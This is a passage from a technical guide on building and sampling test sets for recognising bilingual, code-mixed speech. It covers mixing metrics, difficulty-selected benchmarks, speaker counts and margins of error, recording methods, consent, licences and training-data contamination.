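- **Which of two recognisers to buy.** Both can run on the same recordings, so a modest set may be enough.
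- **Whether a recogniser is accurate enough to use at all.** The hospital needs an error rate that holds for its own callers, so the recordings have to resemble the calls.
- **Whether some patients would get worse transcripts than others.** This takes enough speakers from each group to compare them.
- **Which words and situations cause errors.** Here the hospital can pick recordings because they are difficult.

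### The axes to sample

Speech varies in many ways that affect recognition. These are the main ones, with examples from the hospital:

| Axis | What varies among the callers |
|---|---|
| Language pair | Mostly Spanish–English, perhaps also Vietnamese–English |
| Regional variety | Mexican, Honduran or Cuban Spanish |
| Speaker | Age, sex, schooling and first language |
| Topic | Appointments, medicines, bills |
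| Setting | A quiet kitchen, a moving car, a speakerphone |
| Amount of mixing | All Spanish, a few English words, or half and half |

Age and sex are easy to overlook. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) analyses Fair-Speech, a collection of English recordings with details about each speaker. Men had a far higher WER than women, and people aged 31 to 45 had the highest WER of any age group. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced the collection, also found a significant difference between the sexes and relates it to a sociolinguistic finding that women tend to speak in a more standard way.

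An unbalanced sample distorts the average error rate. Women recorded about 85% of the utterances in the English–Yoruba set that Okocha and Grant used, so its error rates mostly reflect women's speech. Only two of Dahal and Dahal's 57 Nepali speakers were over 45, too few to estimate how well systems recognise older people's speech.

Two regional varieties, two sexes, three age bands, three topics, two settings and three levels of language mixing make 216 combinations, too many for a small test to cover. But variety, sex and age divide the speakers into only twelve groups, and each speaker can talk about all three topics in both settings. A tester can set quotas for the few speaker characteristics that matter most to the decision and note the others.

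### Dialects within a language pair

A test can balance its language pairs and still miss most of the dialects within them. For example, the Saudi Arabic–English recordings of Abdoli and colleagues include at least two dialects, Najdi and Hijazi, but the researchers report one combined error rate. They could not calculate separate rates because some of the source transcripts had no dialect label. They recommend treating dialect as a separate variable when sampling.

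A combined word error rate (WER) can hide poor performance on one dialect. In an invented example, Najdi speakers supply 80% of the words in a test and have a WER of 15%, while Hijazi speakers supply 20% and have a WER of 45%. The overall WER is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 21%. A company that accepts any overall WER under 25% would buy the system, although it makes nearly one error for every two words Hijazi callers say.

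Results can also differ between varieties of a European language. In *CoSE-E*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight recognisers on synthetic helpdesk requests that mix English into several languages. Seven had a higher WER on the Canadian French requests than on the French ones, but five did better on Canadian French by a score that checks whether the transcript keeps the key facts. Each variety had only two synthetic voices and its own sentences, so the test cannot show which is harder. Still, the differences give a buyer in Montreal a reason not to rely on a figure for French.

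### Measuring the amount of mixing

Testers usually report the Code-Mixing Index (CMI), for how evenly the languages are mixed, and the switch count. The formula for the index is:

**CMI = 100 × (1 − w / (n − u))**

Here *n* is the number of words in the utterance, *u* is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names, and *w* is the number in the most-used language. If no word belongs to a particular language, the index is 0. With two languages, the index cannot exceed 50, because the most-used one accounts for at least half of the words not counted in *u*. Utterances with three or more languages can score higher.

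The switch count is the number of switch points in the utterance. Two utterances can have the same CMI and very different switch counts, as in these invented examples, with the English in bold:

| | Utterance A | Utterance B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Mañana no puedo ir a la oficina, **I'm working remotely** | El **meeting** con mi **manager** es antes del **lunch** mañana |
| Meaning | I can't go to the office tomorrow, I'm working remotely | The meeting with my manager is before lunch tomorrow |
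| Spanish and English words | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| CMI | 100 × (1 − 7/10) = 30 | 100 × (1 − 7/10) = 30 |
| Switch points | 1 (*I'm*) | 6 (*meeting, con, manager, es, lunch, mañana*) |

The two utterances test different abilities. A recogniser that chooses one language per segment could transcribe utterance A correctly if it happened to cut the audio at the comma, but it would have no good place to cut utterance B.

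The numbers also depend on how the tester treats loanwords. *Lunch* appears in Spanish dictionaries, and a tester who counts it as Spanish would give B a CMI of 20 and four switch points.

Real collections differ in the same way. Ashungafac and colleagues found that their Akan speakers mix the languages most evenly but seldom switch, while their Swahili speakers switch often. The Spanish–English parts of CoSE-E and of SwitchLingua, another test set, both have a CMI of 32 and average about seven switches per utterance. But according to Gupta and colleagues, the SwitchLingua utterances are more than twice as long, so they have only 0.13 switches per word, against 0.29 in CoSE-E. A tester should therefore report switches per word as well as per utterance.

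Published CMI figures are often not comparable, for two reasons:

- **There are two formulas.** Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, describe a later version that takes a weighted average of the index above and the share of words that are switch points. With equal weights and both parts on a scale of 0 to 100, A would score 20 and B 45.
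- **Some averages leave out single-language utterances.** In *ZAEBUC-Spoken* (2024), a corpus of Arabic and English speech, mixed utterances have an average CMI of 20. They make up only 19% of the corpus, so the average over all utterances would be about 4.

Neither number measures difficulty directly. Srivastava and Singh shuffled the words of a Hindi–English sentence into nonsense, and its CMI stayed the same.

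People from the same community can also mix languages very differently. Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos (2026), in *Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing*, analysed ten recordings of Spanish–English bilinguals in northern New Mexico. The share of Spanish words ranged from 19% to 89%, and how often a speaker switched did not depend on how balanced the two languages were. A test with only a few speakers could easily miss one end of that range.

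### Representative and difficult samples

A representative sample contains each kind of speech in proportion to how often it occurs. The hospital could get one by picking calls at random. A sample chosen for difficulty contains utterances that someone expects recognisers to get wrong.

Most utterances in a representative sample of bilingual speech may contain only one language. Pattichis and colleagues cite two collections of Spanish–English conversation in which speakers changed language at only 6% and 2% of the possible points between words. The Spanish–English utterances in CoSE-E switch at 29% of words, but CoSE-E excludes single-language utterances by design. Such utterances make up 58% of SEAME and 67% of ASCEND, two widely used collections of Mandarin–English speech.

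Pattichis and colleagues point out that two research teams put the share of mixed utterances in the same bilingual corpus at 5.8% and 9.2%. A tester who wants the sample to match real traffic should use the same definition of a mixed utterance when counting them in each.

A sample of difficult recordings yields more errors per hour of transcription, which helps in comparing systems or learning what goes wrong. However, its average error rate describes only the difficult cases.

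### How Perle chose difficult utterances

The benchmark by Abdoli and colleagues at the company Perle AI is a well-documented example of a test made up of utterances chosen for difficulty. In May 2026 it had 300 for each of its four language pairs, selected in three steps.

**1. A rule-based score.** The researchers began with transcripts of conversations between multilingual speakers. A program gave each transcript a score from 0 to 10, based on five features:

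- how evenly the two scripts share the letters (30% of the score), with full marks when the rarer script has at least 35% of them;
- how often the script changes from one word to the next (30%), with full marks for a change every two words;
- words that blend the languages, such as an English noun with the Arabic for "the" attached (20%), with full marks for three;
- length (10%), with no marks below five words and full marks from 25;
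- variety of vocabulary (10%).

An Egyptian Arabic sentence meaning "Call me on the mobile tomorrow", with one English word, scored 5.54. A longer sentence about a confusing screen design, with six changes of script, scored 8.37.

**2. Ratings from two language models.** GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both rated the remaining transcripts from 1 to 10, based on blended words, frequency of switching, slang mixed with jargon, words that sound plausible in either language, names and technical terms, and awkward spelling. The researchers averaged the two overall ratings.

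3. For each pair, they kept the 300 transcripts with the highest average, using the rule-based score to break ties. Native speakers then performed them.

| Pair | Transcripts scored by rule | Sent to the language models | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic–English | 9,153 | 1,200 | 300 | 3% |
| Saudi Arabic–English | 5,000, drawn at random from 27,190 | 1,500 | 300 | 6% |
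| Persian–English | 1,934 | 600 | 300 | 16% |
| German–English | 860 | 860 | 300 | 35% |

The rule-based score does not work for German and English because they share a script. Its two script-based features are always zero, so no German utterance can score above 4. The researchers therefore sent every German transcript to the language models.

The German set contains a third of all the available transcripts, while the Egyptian Arabic set contains only the hardest 3%. Systems made far fewer errors on the German set. The researchers attribute this to the shared script, but the less strict selection may also explain part of the gap.

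The judges also worked from text alone. They could not consider a strong accent, fast speech or a bad line, so the set is difficult only in ways that show in a transcript.

### Results by difficulty

Abdoli and colleagues sorted all the utterances by their rule-based score, divided them into four equal groups and calculated the average WER for each:

| Difficulty | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Google Chirp 3 | OpenAI gpt-4o-transcribe | Azure Speech |
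|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 2.0% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 17.1% |
| Second | 13.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Third | 15.0% | 54.4% | 48.7% | 54.2% |
| Hardest quarter | 20.0% | 61.5% | 45.2% | 52.2% |

Scribe v2 and Chirp 3 are 2.4 percentage points apart in the easiest quarter and 41.5 points apart in the hardest. The researchers conclude that an overall average hides large differences between systems, and that the rising error rates confirm that the score measures difficulty.

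The table is weaker evidence for the score than it looks, because the jump in error rates between the easiest quarter and the next is probably a difference between German and the other languages. German utterances cannot score above 4, so they probably fill most of the easiest quarter. On the German set alone, Scribe v2 had a WER of 1.8%, Chirp 3 4.1% and Azure 17.1%, almost the same as in the easiest quarter.

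Beyond the easiest quarter, Scribe v2 and Chirp 3 keep getting worse, but gpt-4o-transcribe and Azure do slightly better in the hardest quarter than in the third. Chirp 3's steep rise in errors may partly reflect which languages are in each quarter. It had a WER of 59.7% on Egyptian Arabic and did worse on Saudi Arabic, so its average of 39.4% over the four pairs implies a rate below about 34% on Persian. A quarter with more Persian and less Arabic would therefore look easier for Chirp 3, regardless of how much mixing it contained. Dividing each language pair into its own quarters would separate the effect of language from the effect of mixing.

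### From difficult utterances to ordinary traffic

These figures do not estimate the error rate a company would see on its own calls. The method discarded the easier utterances, so nobody knows how well the systems would have transcribed them. The benchmark also does not show how often difficult utterances occur in a given company's traffic. Abdoli and colleagues advise companies to test on samples of their own traffic instead of relying on any single published WER, including the paper's own.

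A tester can still record extra difficult speech and get a valid overall figure, provided that the sample within each kind of speech is random and the tester knows how common each kind is. Suppose that 20% of the words in the hospital's calls come from mixed utterances. The tester records equal amounts of mixed and single-language speech and measures a WER of 30% on the mixed half and 10% on the other. The plain average is 20%, but the estimate for the hospital's calls is:

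**0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14%**

The hospital also gets a more reliable figure for mixed speech than it would from a purely random sample of the same size. If it adds utterances picked for their difficulty, it should keep them in a separate set with a separate score.

### How many speakers

Testers often judge the size of a test by its number of words. With 10,000 words and a WER of 20%, the usual formula for the margin of error gives:

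**1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points either way**

The formula treats each word as an independent trial, but words from the same person are not independent, because a recogniser that transcribes someone poorly does so in most of their sentences. If the 10,000 words come from ten people, the result depends heavily on which ten the tester recorded.

Suppose that speakers' true error rates vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 14% and 26%. The margin that comes from the choice of speakers is:

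**1.96 × 6 / √(number of speakers)**

The margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points either way for ten speakers and 1.9 for forty. With ten speakers, a measured word error rate of 20% is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 16% to 24%. Recording more words from the same ten people would hardly narrow that range.

Survey researchers have a formula that combines both sources of uncertainty, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to tests of AI systems. The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate:

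**design effect = 1 + ρ × (words per speaker − 1)**

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between speakers. In this example, it is 0.06² / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.0225. With 1,000 words per speaker, even this small value gives a design effect of about 23.5, so the 10,000 words give only as much information as about 425 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √23.5, from 0.8 points to 3.8. With forty speakers and 250 words each, it is 2.0 points.

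Experiments on real speech also show that the simple formula gives margins of error that are too narrow. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared two recognisers on everyday conversations and on meetings. Allowing for errors that cluster within a conversation or a speaker made the margins about 1.5 times as wide for the conversations and twice as wide for the meetings.

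The 6 points are an assumption, and the true figure depends on the community and the system. In *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (2022), researchers held out one speaker at a time from the training data. The gap between the speakers with the lowest and highest WER was about 13 points in Iban, a language of Borneo, and 55 points in Fongbe, a language of Benin. A tester can record a dozen people first, calculate how much their error rates vary, and then decide how many more to recruit.

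Comparing groups of speakers takes more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each needs about:

**16 × (standard deviation / difference)² speakers**

If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 5-point difference between groups takes about 23 speakers per group, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 64. Results from smaller groups are usually inconclusive. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, the error rates for most first languages did not differ significantly from the average, because the Fair-Speech dataset has too few speakers of each. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) warn in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* that ignoring differences between individual speakers can also lead to wrong conclusions about groups.

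Comparing two systems takes fewer speakers if both transcribe the same recordings. A speaker who is hard to understand usually raises both error rates, so the difference between the systems varies less than either rate. On the meetings, Liu and Peng measured an improvement of 1.8 points with a margin of only 0.3 points, even after allowing for the clustering.

For the hospital, forty callers with 250 words each would be a reasonable start. At about 150 words a minute, that is just over an hour of speech to transcribe. It would be enough to judge whether a recogniser's WER is nearer 15% or 20%, but too little to compare three age groups.

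## Collecting the recordings

A tester can get speech for a test set by recording people talking, using audio that is already online, having bilingual speakers read prepared sentences, or having a speech synthesiser read them.

| | Recorded conversation | Found audio | Sentences read aloud | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | High, if the speakers relax | High, but mostly broadcast speech | Real voices, scripted words | Lowest |
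| Control | Over speakers and setting, less over mixing | Little | High | Highest |
| Cost | Highest, mainly for transcription | No recording, same transcription | Readers' time, little transcription | Lowest |
| Consent | Speakers can give it directly | Usually only the uploader's licence | Speakers can give it directly | Needed from anyone whose voice the synthesiser copies |
| Risk that systems trained on it | Low while it stays private | High | Low for the audio, higher for the text | Low for the audio, higher for the text |

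Published labels are not always a reliable guide to how a collection was made. Agro and colleagues list 22 public collections of mixed speech and mark 14 as spontaneous. One of the 14 comes from South African soap operas, but Yan and colleagues list it as scripted.

### Recorded conversation

In 2008 a team from Bangor University in Wales recorded Spanish–English bilinguals in Miami. The team expected people to keep to one language with a stranger, so they recorded pairs of friends or relatives (Deuchar, Davies and colleagues, 2014, *Building Bilingual Corpora*). Each volunteer chose a partner and a place. The researcher told them the study was about how bilinguals communicate, without mentioning language mixing, then clipped a microphone to each speaker and left. The pair talked for 35 to 40 minutes. The team later cut the first five minutes, in case the recorder had made the speakers self-conscious.

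The Bangor Miami corpus has 35 hours of speech from 84 speakers, according to BangorTalk's *Documentation file for the Bangor Miami Corpus* (2025). One speaker, whom the team calls María, wore a small recorder on her belt at work and at home. The team used her recordings to check whether the half-hour sessions had inhibited people's language mixing. She made 42 recordings, but only 15 were clear enough to transcribe.

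Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2010) recorded bilinguals in Singapore and Malaysia for *SEAME*, the standard Mandarin–English collection, and found that interviews produced more language mixing than conversations. An hour of free conversation contained only about ten minutes of speech that mixed languages within a sentence. Most of the speakers were students used to speaking English on campus. In the interviews, speakers usually gave a mixed answer to a question that mixed the two languages and an English answer to a question in English.

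These experiences are compatible if people mix languages when the person they are talking to does. A tester who wants mixed speech should therefore pair speakers with a friend or interviewer who mixes languages. However, the amount of mixing then depends partly on the partner, so it is not an estimate of how much the community mixes in general.

The share of mixed speech in the recordings affects the cost of collecting it. By 2010 the SEAME team had recorded 90 hours in Singapore, from interviews and conversations, and 30 hours in Malaysia, from interviews alone. Each country supplied about 15 hours of mixed speech. The team transcribed only that part at first and added most of the rest later. The final collection has 192 hours from 156 speakers. Of its 110,145 transcribed segments, 48% are in one language, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Description of the SEAME* (2014). The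 share is 58% in another published count, so it depends on how the counter divides the speech. Transcribing the single-language parts costs more, but a tester needs them to measure how well a system handles the same speakers when they are not mixing languages.

A large collection can still yield a small test set. The two SEAME subsets commonly used for testing have ten speakers each, with 7.5 and 3.9 hours of speech, according to *SEAME dev set* on GitHub. With so few speakers, the error rate can change by several points depending on who is included.

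For *ArzEn*, a collection of Egyptian Arabic mixed with English, Hamed, Vu and Abdennadher (2020) controlled the interviews more tightly. They held 38, each about 19 minutes long, in a soundproof room at a private university in Cairo. One man and one woman conducted all of them and asked the same questions in the same way, so that differences in mixing would come from the speakers. This setup produced a narrow sample. Every speaker studied or worked at the university, which teaches in English. All were between 18 and 35, 63% had attended private English schools, and 41% described their mother tongue as a mixture of Arabic and English.

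Hamed and colleagues also reported that each hour of speech took eight hours to transcribe, sixteen to revise and segment, and about 25 minutes to label with speaker identities. That comes to about 290 hours for a 12-hour collection. At the same rate, the speech from the Houston hospital's forty callers, just over an hour in total, would take about 27 hours of work after recording.

### Two languages and three microphones

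For *MUSCAT*, a newer set of recorded conversations, Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of bilinguals discuss a scientific paper that both knew. One person spoke English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese, and each understood the other's language. The six conversations have eleven speakers, about 65 minutes of speech and 9,066 words.

Assigning the languages makes it easy to test whether a recogniser can follow a change of speaker and language, but it produces little mixing within sentences. The speakers of the other four languages used only 183 English words between them, from 9 in the Chinese speech to 103 in the Vietnamese. Results from so few words are unstable. Whisper got seven of the nine English words in the Chinese speech wrong (77.8%) and another model, SALMONN, got six wrong (66.7%), so a single word accounts for the 11-point difference.

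For MUSCAT, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues recorded every conversation on three devices at once: a video-conferencing unit, a small microphone array attached to a Raspberry Pi computer, and smart glasses worn by one speaker. They cut the audio into segments by hand and ran Whisper on all three versions.

| Whisper's WER | Glasses | Conferencing unit | Microphone array |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six conversations | 12.1% | 13.0% | 18.7% |
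| The English speaker who wore the glasses | 15.1% | 21.2% | 39.1% |

The words and voices are the same across each row, so the whole difference comes from the equipment and its position. For one person, changing the device more than doubled the error rate. The hospital should therefore record its callers over the telephone, through the same system that will feed the recogniser. Studio recordings would make every system seem more accurate than it will be in use.

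### Found audio

Online video and podcasts are a quick source of natural mixed speech. The largest recent test set of this kind is AfriSwitch, which Ashungafac and colleagues released in August 2026 with 61.36 hours of speech in 16 African languages and varieties. They built it in five steps:

1. Bilingual annotators from African crowdsourcing platforms picked YouTube videos and podcasts in which they heard people mixing languages. They used only material with permissive licences.
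2. Software cut the audio at silences and joined short pieces into segments of up to 40 seconds, because a longer segment is more likely to contain a switch.
3. Bilingual native speakers transcribed and reviewed the segments, and a second annotator checked the result independently.
4. Software labelled each word as English or not English. People checked the labels on some clips in each language.
5. In each language, the researchers dropped the 5% of utterances with the fewest characters per second and the 5% with the most, because the text probably didn't match the audio.

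The last step catches bad transcripts with little effort, but it also removes some of the fastest and slowest speech. Recognisers make more errors on fast speech, so the filter may make the test slightly easier than the original material.

The annotators were college-educated, aged 18 to 35, and earned $10 to $50 an hour, which Ashungafac and colleagues describe as above local market rates. If the work took as long per recorded hour as it did for ArzEn, the whole set would have taken about 1,500 hours of labor and cost between $15,000 and $75,000. Using existing audio saves the cost of recording, but transcription accounts for most of the expense.

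AfriSwitch also has the widest published comparison of how people mix African languages with English. The table shows seven of its 16 languages, with utterance lengths and switches per minute calculated from the published totals.

| Language | Hours | Average utterance | Switch points per utterance | Switch points per minute | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 1.95 | 8 seconds | 4.95 | 39 | 17.5 |
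| Yoruba | 5.00 | 10 seconds | 5.33 | 33 | 22.9 |
| Swahili | 3.89 | 22 seconds | 10.29 | 29 | 25.7 |
| Luganda | 1.21 | 12 seconds | 3.97 | 20 | 25.6 |
| Amharic | 5.00 | 15 seconds | 4.60 | 19 | 13.1 |
| Akan | 5.00 | 13 seconds | 2.89 | 13 | 28.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 4.56 | 9 seconds | 1.46 | 10 | 4.2 |

Yoruba and Wolof speakers switch languages more often per minute than Swahili speakers, whose utterances are about twice as long as the average. Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that Swahili speakers switch far more often than the others, but this is true only per utterance. Akan speakers seldom switch on either measure.

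The Wolof figure is the least certain because the labels only distinguish English from everything else, and many Wolof speakers mix in French. A switch into French either goes uncounted or gets the wrong label. Nigerian Pidgin has a low index because the labels treat most of its English-derived vocabulary as Pidgin.

Found audio has other limits as a test. Ashungafac and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube and podcasts contain more interviews and public discussion than private talk, and more people who are used to a microphone. The annotators also chose recordings because they contained mixing, so the set can't be used to estimate how common mixing is. The published files have no speaker labels, so a tester can't tell how many people the 362 Luganda utterances come from or calculate a margin of error that allows for differences between speakers.

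### Sentences read aloud

Prepared sentences let the tester choose which words and language switches the test contains, and each sentence also serves as a first transcript. But someone has to write sentences that bilinguals would say. Perle's method avoids part of this problem because its native speakers performed transcripts of real conversations. More often, a language model writes the text.

For *Can we train ASR systems on Code-switch without real code-switch data?*, Nguyen and Tran (2025) recorded Singaporeans speaking conversations that ChatGPT had written. They collected 11.6 hours of Malay mixed with English and 7.5 hours of Mandarin mixed with Malay. They lacked the resources to do the same for Tamil and English, so they joined existing recordings in the two languages. The joined recordings change language only between sentences.

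| Test set | CMI | Switching rate (I-Index) |
|---|---|---|
| Malay–English, read | 36.9 | 39.4 |
| Mandarin–Malay, read | 18.2 | 16.8 |
| Tamil–English, joined recordings | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| SEAME, natural Mandarin–English | 15.4 | 14.2 |

The I-Index is roughly the number of switches per hundred places where the speaker could have switched. Nguyen and Tran suggest that SEAME's lower figures might make it an easier test. ChatGPT may also mix languages more than people do. In two collections of Spanish–English conversation, speakers switched at 6% and 2% of the possible points. The language pairs differ, so the comparison is not conclusive, but an I-Index of 39 is high enough that a tester should ask local speakers whether anyone talks like that.

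Yan and colleagues did ask when they made CS-FLEURS, which covers 113 language pairs. For the part that people read aloud, they took the FLEURS test sentences in 14 languages and had GPT-4o combine each with its English version. They used three kinds of prompt:

- **Basic.** GPT-4o received only the two versions of the sentence.
- **Grammar-based.** It also received a list of English words that could be inserted without breaking the grammar of either language, following a theory of Shana Poplack's.
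- **Prediction-based.** It received instead a list of English words that a separate model predicted a bilingual would switch into.

For ten of the languages, the prompt also had an example of mixing languages within a word, such as *spoilearon*, which puts a Spanish past-tense ending on the English *spoil*.

The software picked one of the three versions at random for each sentence. The 21 bilingual readers rejected a sentence if it was not mixed or had lost the original meaning. They recorded the others and rated each from 0 (unnatural) to 2 (perfectly natural). Another person then listened to the recordings. The finished part has 17 hours of speech, with one to four readers per language pair.

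| Prompt | Rejected | Accepted but rated unnatural | Somewhat natural | Perfectly natural | Average rating | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.5% | 31.7% | 25.4% | 34.4% | 1.03 | 25.5 |
| Grammar-based | 12.2% | 44.7% | 21.2% | 21.9% | 0.74 | 31.0 |
| Prediction-based | 11.8% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 43.7% | 1.28 | 21.1 |

The ratings show that a switch can be grammatical and still sound wrong. The grammar-based prompt produced the most mixing and the least natural sentences. Yan and colleagues noticed that it often inserted English function words, such as *the* and *of*. The prediction-based prompt mostly inserted nouns, verbs and other content words. This fits the finding that Czech–English bilinguals tend to switch for the words that carry the most information.

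Yan and colleagues' summary of the ratings is also too favourable. They write that readers found over 80% of the prediction-based sentences somewhat or perfectly natural, but the table gives 69% of all the sentences, or 78% of the accepted ones. More importantly, the readers did not reject sentences for sounding unnatural, so those sentences are still in the test. If the three prompts were used equally often, readers rated more than a third of the recorded sentences as unnatural.

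A local test builder can easily do better by asking two or three people to rate each sentence and dropping every sentence rated 0. Using more than one rater helps because a single reader may reject a sentence that a neighbour would say.

GPT-4o also mixed some languages much more than others. The average CMI in the read part was 7.0 for Korean and 39.8 for Spanish. So a difference in error rates between these two pairs would reflect the amount of mixing as well as the languages.

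### Synthetic voices

Yan and colleagues could not find bilingual readers for most of the 113 pairs, so they made the rest of CS-FLEURS by software alone. They also gave up on GPT-4o for the text because of its cost, its uneven mixing and the likelihood of more bad sentences in less common languages. Instead, they used a simple procedure called align-then-swap:

1. Software matches each word of a sentence with its counterpart in the translation.
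2. It picks 30% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs at random.
3. It replaces them with their counterparts from the other language.

In an invented example, the method could combine "the doctor reads the long letter" and *el médico lee la carta larga* into *el doctor lee la letter larga*. By design, it never inserts function words. It also gives a similar amount of mixing in every language, with a standard deviation in the code-mixing index (CMI) of 4.0 across twelve language pairs, against 10.8 for GPT-4o's sentences. But it picks words at random, ignoring which ones bilinguals tend to switch, and nobody rated the results.

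The researchers then used two speech synthesisers to turn the sentences into audio. XTTS-v2, which supports 17 languages, voiced 16 pairs with English and 60 without, such as Arabic–French and Hindi–Japanese. It copied the voice of a FLEURS reader and used its setting for the matrix language throughout each sentence. For 45 pairs with English, many involving less common languages, the researchers generated each single-language stretch separately with Meta's MMS voices and joined the pieces with a tenth of a second of silence. As a result, the voice often changes mid-sentence.

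No bilingual speaker checked the output. The researchers used another program to measure how well each recording matched its text, and discarded the worst 5% in each language. This filter removes unintelligible speech but can't detect fluent sentences that nobody would say.

Synthetic speech is not much harder for a recogniser than human read speech. On single-language sentences, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate (CER) of 5.7% on the human FLEURS recordings and 7.6% on XTTS-v2's versions. In the comparison with MMS voices, the CER was 22.0% on the human recordings and 22.3% on the synthetic ones. The human speakers were reading carefully, so these results are not evidence that a synthetic test predicts errors on conversation.

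Synthetic speech is most useful when the tester needs to change one thing at a time. ServiceNow's researchers, for example, could produce every utterance in one mixed-language and two single-language versions. A tester can also generate a few hundred sentences in a day to find which words the recognizer gets wrong, then record people saying those words.

### Recognition results on CS-FLEURS

Whisper's error rate on mixed speech depended strongly on whether the two languages share a script. Yan and colleagues report these character error rates for Whisper large-v3:

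| Part of CS-FLEURS | Pairs with the same script | Pairs with different scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers, 14 pairs with English | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| XTTS-v2 voices, 16 pairs with English | 8.5% | 37.2% |
| XTTS-v2 voices, 60 pairs without English | 9.9% | 40.7% |
| Joined MMS voices, 45 pairs with English | 28.3% | 51.6% |

The human recordings show the same pattern, which suggests that the synthetic voices did not cause it. Yan and colleagues take the pattern to mean that Whisper has difficulty alternating between two scripts in one transcript.

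Script probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The same-script pairs in the human recordings all involve European languages, such as German, Spanish and Czech, for which Whisper had plenty of training data. Those sentences also contain about twice as much mixing, and so more English, which is Whisper's strongest language. To isolate the effect of script, a tester could rescore the same outputs, accepting English words written in either script.

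The joined recordings had a high error rate even when the scripts matched. Whisper had a CER of 22% on single-language speech in those 45 matrix languages, so much of the error does not come from mixing languages.

CS-FLEURS also includes 128 hours of synthetic speech for training. Yan and colleagues trained one model on FLEURS alone and another on FLEURS plus the synthetic speech, then tested both on recordings of human readers. The extra data reduced the CER from 31.8% to 26.2% on the twelve language pairs it covered and from 29.6% to 27.8% on two pairs it did not. This improvement may not fully carry over to conversation, because the training and test sentences come from the same Wikipedia-based collection.

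### Consent and withdrawal

Consent is simplest when testers make the recordings themselves. Bangor's participants signed a form that let researchers use their questionnaire answers anonymously, put the audio and transcripts online under invented names, share the data with other researchers and present extracts. A parent or guardian signed for anyone under 16. Participants could ask the team to delete anything they regretted saying, but very few objected to any part of their recording.

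Recordings of real conversation also capture people who never agreed to be recorded. When a neighbour walked in during one of the Miami sessions, the team replaced the neighbour's words with silence, which sometimes erased part of a participant's speech too. The people María talked to had not signed consent forms, so the transcripts contain only her side. Changing names in a transcript leaves them in the audio, so the team covered names with beeps where sensitive information was involved.

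Found audio gives speakers much weaker protection. A permissive licence means that the uploader has allowed others to reuse the recording, not that a podcast guest has agreed to be in a speech recognition test. AfriSwitch's paper mentions pay for the annotators but none for the speakers. Ashungafac and colleagues left out the links to the original videos to make the creators harder to trace, but this also makes it harder for speakers to discover that the collection contains their voices, which they would need to know before asking to withdraw. Listeners could still recognise a voice, or find an episode by searching for a distinctive sentence.

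The hospital's own calls would be the most realistic recordings, but the patients phoned about their health, not to take part in a test. The hospital could ask callers for permission at the end of a call, or pay bilingual volunteers to act out typical calls with invented medical details. If mostly confident callers agree, the sample will over-represent people who are easier to understand, so it is worth counting how many refuse.

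Testers should plan for speakers to withdraw before they record anyone. Each speaker should have a code that appears on all their files and transcripts, so that these can be found and deleted. The consent form should give a deadline for withdrawing, because nobody can recall copies once the set is public. Removing a speaker also changes the error rate, so testers should number each version of the set and rerun the systems when comparing results from different versions.

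### Licences

A licence can properly allow only what participants consented to, and uses that nobody foresaw can cause trouble years later. The Bangor team collected its Miami recordings in 2008, before anyone trained large language models or cloned voices from short clips. BangorTalk's *bilingual conversational corpora* now states that the consent covered only research and education. It forbids voice cloning, identifying speakers and any commercial application without an equally capable free version. It lets researchers adapt a speech recogniser internally, on local devices and without uploading material to cloud services, but it also forbids using the data to train or modify AI models, which seems to contradict that permission.

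The site also offers the material under the GNU General Public License, a software licence that allows free use and adaptation, so it is unclear which uses the team permits. On a cautious reading, a tester should not send the recordings to a commercial recogniser such as Azure or Scribe, because that means uploading them.

A copy hosted elsewhere can also omit such conditions. Mozilla Data Collective's *Bangor Miami Spanish-English Corpus* (2026) gives a different licence, the GNU Free Documentation License, and lists the forbidden uses as "N/A". It keeps the restriction on training language models but drops the ban on voice cloning. Anyone reusing an old collection should check the terms on its original site.

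For a new test set, the form should ask separately about each use that the tester can foresee:

- running recognisers on the recordings, including those of outside companies
- publishing the recordings, and under what licence
- training recognisers or other AI systems
- copying the speaker's voice

Someone may agree to the first and refuse the rest, which is enough for a private test.

### Keeping the test out of training data

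A system may transcribe a recording it trained on better than new speech from the same person. Found audio, such as podcasts, is the most likely to have been in the training data, because Whisper and other recognisers learned largely from speech on the internet. Testers who collect podcasts can reduce this risk by using episodes published after the systems were released. Because AfriSwitch's links are missing, outsiders can't check the dates of its recordings.

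Publishing a test set creates the same problem for later systems. About 24% of the 127 papers that Agro and colleagues reviewed use SEAME, and its usual split assigns 134 speakers and 101 hours to training. Some systems that a tester compares today may well have been trained on SEAME. AfriSwitch has only a test split, but its Creative Commons Attribution licence allows anyone to train on it.

Test sentences can appear in a model's training data even when the recordings are new. The English and other single-language versions of the sentences in CS-FLEURS have been online for years. A recogniser built on a large language model may have been trained on them, which could help it guess words that are unclear in the audio. Writing new sentences for the test avoids this problem.

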